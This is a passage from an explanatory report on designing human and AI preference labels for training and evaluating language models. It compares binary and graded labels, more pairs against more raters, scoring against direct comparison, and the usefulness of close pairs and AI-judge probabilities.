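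### What does the same rater time buy?

Suppose a binary label takes a rater one minute and a five-answer label takes 10% longer. The 10% is the top of the range that raters in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reported for the extra time needed to enter a price. With 1,100 minutes of rater time, a developer can collect one binary label for each of 1,100 pairs, one five-answer label for each of 1,000 pairs, or two binary labels from different raters for each of 550 pairs.

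The table compares these plans using the same threshold model as the earlier Fisher information calculation. The pairs are either all close (Δ = 0.2) or all lopsided (Δ = 3), and a coin flip settles ties and split votes. The standard errors are calculated as if every pair had the same Δ and showed the same kind of flaw.

| Plan | Correct winners, close pairs | Correct winners, lopsided pairs | Standard error of Δ, close pairs | Standard error of Δ, lopsided pairs |
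|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 pairs, one binary label each | 605 (55%) | 1,048 (95%) | 0.061 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 pairs, one five-answer label each | 544 (54%) | 943 (94%) | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 550 pairs, two binary labels each | 302 (55%) | 524 (95%) | 0.061 | 0.142 |

A developer who only wants to know the winners should buy binary labels for new pairs, whether the pairs are close or lopsided. A second rater doesn't make the winners more accurate, because the second vote changes nothing when the two raters agree, and the developer has to pick the winner at random when they disagree. A third rater would raise accuracy from 95.3% to 99.3% on lopsided pairs and from 55.0% to 57.4% on close ones, but the budget would then cover only 367 pairs.

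Five-answer labels measure Δ slightly better than binary labels on close pairs and much better on lopsided pairs, where binary labels would need more than five times as much rater time to do as well.

On close pairs, the five-answer label loses its advantage if it takes about 23% longer than a binary one, or if having to pick a grade makes raters' judgments 10% noisier. Its advantage on both close and lopsided pairs also assumes that the grade comes from the same judgment as the choice and that the developer knows the thresholds between grades. If the size of a grade were unrelated to the true difference, as in the model that Xu and colleagues analyzed, the extra 10% of time would bring no benefit and binary labels would be better on both kinds of pair.

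A second rater provides evidence of whether the split of opinion differs between pairs. Suppose 60% of all votes favor the longer response. It could be that 60% of people prefer it in every pair, or that everyone prefers it in half of the pairs and only 20% do in the rest. One vote per pair can't distinguish these cases. With two votes per pair, the raters would agree 52% of the time in the first case and 84% of the time in the second.

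### More pairs or more raters?

Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that paying for extra raters is usually a poor use of money when the goal is to find the better of two classifiers, despite the popular argument that a majority vote gives cleaner labels. Reward models that predict which response people prefer are classifiers in this sense.

Suppose one model is more accurate than the other by ε, and each rater gives the correct label with probability q. The better model's expected lead on the test is then (2q − 1)ε, or 0.4ε if q is 0.7. A majority of three such raters is right 78.4% of the time, which multiplies the lead by 1.42, to 0.568ε. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many pairs, with one label each, makes the random error √3 = 1.73 times smaller. This is the better choice, because taking a majority of three never multiplies the lead by more than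 1.5.

Dorner and Hardt prove the result for large budgets and check billions of smaller cases by computer. It can fail if new items are expensive, if raters' mistakes tend to favor the worse model, or if majority voting happens to correct labels in a way that favors the better model. It also assumes that each item has a correct answer, so it doesn't apply to a developer who wants to know how many raters disagree with the majority.

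Training results also favor labeling many pairs once over labeling fewer pairs repeatedly, though the evidence is weaker. In *Judging with Confidence*, researchers trained AI judges to predict the share of people who would prefer a response, using either 50,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The best Gemma judge trained on the larger set agreed with the majority on 87.1% of test pairs, compared with 83.1% for the best one trained on the smaller set. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger set's greater variety of prompts. But they used reinforcement learning for the larger set and supervised training for the smaller one, so the method may explain part of the difference. The labels also came from a Gemini model playing randomly chosen personas, not from people.

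*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) aimed to predict how a panel of human raters would label emotions in dialogue. Spreading a fixed labeling budget across more items gave better predictions than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The second extra label on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first.

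The advice reverses when a developer wants to measure the disagreement itself. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of labels that would give reproducible evaluations while taking disagreement into account. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one measure, but the best plan almost always used more than ten raters per item. Measures that depend on the full spread of answers benefited most from additional raters.

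### When a score hides a preference

A developer can always compare two written scores and keep only the order, so the scores contain at least as much information as the choice they imply. But asking raters for scores may not reveal the order as well as asking for it directly.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring against comparison in seven tasks, each given to 100 online workers. Half the versions asked for numbers, and half asked which of two items had the larger number. When people estimated the distances between pairs of cities, the order implied by their numbers was wrong 46% of the time. When they compared the distances directly, they were wrong 17% of the time. The error rates were 18% and 6% for the areas of circles, and 46% and 40% for counting spelling mistakes. Comparing produced fewer errors or less disagreement in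 all seven tasks.

People also finished the comparison versions in 27% to 73% of the time the rating versions took, though probably partly because the questions came in pairs and needed fewer answers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a study with eight participants, also found comparisons slightly faster and more consistent than ratings.

Numerical scores can still be more accurate than comparisons when the aim is to estimate how large each value is. When Shah and colleagues estimated true values from five workers' answers, comparisons gave about half the squared error for city distances, but scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy. The later paper *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the better choice depends on the noise in each kind of answer and the range of true values,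 not on the number of items or answers. A developer can therefore use a small pilot to choose between them. All of these studies compared choices with separate scores, so they support asking for comparisons but are not evidence against adding a grade to each comparison.

AI judges can lose even more by scoring responses separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses to Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs. Choosing the highest-scoring of four responses achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

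Landesberg then showed the same judge both responses at once for 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although a reference score favored one response. When comparing these directly, the judge chose a response in 97.9% of them, even though it was allowed to declare a tie, and was right in 78.5% of cases. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose reference scores were far apart. A coarse score can thus lose more information than a binary choice, even though it has many more possible values.

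Breaking ties alone doesn't ensure accurate picks. In a test with 500 prompts, scoring every response five times and averaging the scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the share of correct picks only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Direct comparison was not always better than separate scoring. When GPT-4.1-mini judged all six pairs among four responses, it achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 26.2% when it scored each response separately. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons in this format, at 68.6% against 79.8%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are closer to how a developer would pick the best of four responses.

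These results come from model judges, and people may behave differently. Bansal and colleagues' raters also gave ties more often when they scored responses separately, but the difference was only about ten percentage points.

### Are close pairs worth keeping?

If binary labels are cheap, a developer might collect many and keep only the pairs with a clear winner, as Meta did for Llama 3. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the close pairs are useless. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from AI models, and measured closeness by the difference between the two ratings. About half of the pairs differed by less than one point.

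When researchers trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the results got worse as the two responses' ratings got closer. One possible reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar, which makes the model more likely to produce something else.

They then trained on the clear pairs with DPO, from the largest rating difference to the smallest. For the 7,387 closest pairs, they trained the model to reproduce the chosen response and left out the rejected one. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

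| Training | Close pairs in the second stage | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Mixed method | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Mixed method | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Mixed method | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The mixed method improved on DPO only when it used the length-adjusted measure and treated a small share of the pairs as close. Even its best version did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, winning 26.3% of comparisons to DPO's 31.2%. With a Mistral model, however, it matched or beat DPO on all the tests.

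The study is good evidence that the text in close pairs is useful for training, but poor evidence that the labels are. Training a model to copy the chosen response makes no use of the fact that it beat another one. If the two responses are nearly equal in quality, copying the rejected one might have worked almost as well. Training on the rejected responses would be a simple way to test this.

Whether a pair is worth labeling is a separate decision. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited labeling budget was better spent on pairs that the current model scored similarly. This doesn't contradict Pang and colleagues, because a model can give similar scores to two responses of very different quality if it hasn't yet learned to tell them apart. A label for such a pair teaches it something new. However, the study used simulated raters and counted every label equally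 against the budget, whereas real raters may need longer for difficult pairs.

### Can an AI judge supply the strength?

An AI judge can assign a preference probability to every pair without taking more of the raters' time, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that probability to a reward difference. If the probabilities are accurate, collecting binary labels from people and preference strengths from a model would be attractive.

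Without special training, language models often estimate preference probabilities poorly. *Judging with Confidence* asked Gemma-2-9B how likely one response was to be preferred, and its answers typically differed from the share of ten votes by about 35 percentage points. Training reduced this error to 28 points, part of which remains because ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true share. Qwen-2.5-7B picked the same winner after the two responses swapped places only 50% of the time before training, and 90% of the time after it. In the test against human experts, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority on 73.2% of items, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but this test measured only the verdict and not the probability.

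Calibration also depends on how the model is asked for its judgment. Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.12 when GPT-5 stated a probability, compared with 0.27 for probabilities taken from its choice of words.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared models' probabilities with human votes on how to categorize texts. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the probabilities were closer to the spread of human votes than the models' single best answers were. This is easy to achieve, because a single answer implies that everyone agrees. More impressively, among texts that a model had put in the same category, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for that category. This didn't hold for the "mixed" category, where a measure of doubt might be most useful.

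*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a judge's probabilities as preference strengths, so a question counts for less when a simulated student barely prefers one answer. As a check, two of the researchers judged the same pairs. If two people each independently pick the judge's favorite with probability p, they should agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is 52% when p is 0.6 and 82% when p is 0.9. The researchers' agreement was close to these figures. With only two raters, both of them authors, the result is encouraging but preliminary.

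Even perfect probabilities would supply only the information that many binary votes could, so they couldn't show that the dangerous medical advice matters more than the typo. A judge could therefore match people's vote shares without weighing the two errors as people do. To test how it weighs them, a developer would have to ask it to choose between improvements to different answers and compare its choices with people's.

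### Matching the label to the purpose

Binary votes work well for ranking models by how often people prefer their answers, but they can hide rare but severe failures. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of models' outputs. The damaged models fell to near the bottom under two measures of distance from a correct text, but the rankings from Bradley-Terry and a third direct measure hardly changed. A ruined answer loses one comparison, just as a slightly worse answer does, so damage to 5% of a model's answers can lower its win rate by at most five percentage points. A developer who cares about such failures has to count them separately.

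| Purpose | Label design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | One binary label for each of many varied prompts, and a separate count of serious errors | New prompts usually reduce random error more than repeated votes do, but a win rate hides how bad the losses are |
| Training a reward model | One binary label for each of many varied pairs, with a stored grade if it adds little time | Variety helps the model score new responses, and grades add most on lopsided pairs |
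| Weighing risks | Graded or priced differences on a smaller set, including choices between improvements to different answers | Raters agree about trivial and dangerous flaws alike, so votes on single prompts can't show which matters more |
| Detecting contested prompts | More than ten raters per pair, with every answer stored and some questions repeated days later | One vote can't reveal a split, and repeated answers help separate doubt from firm disagreement |
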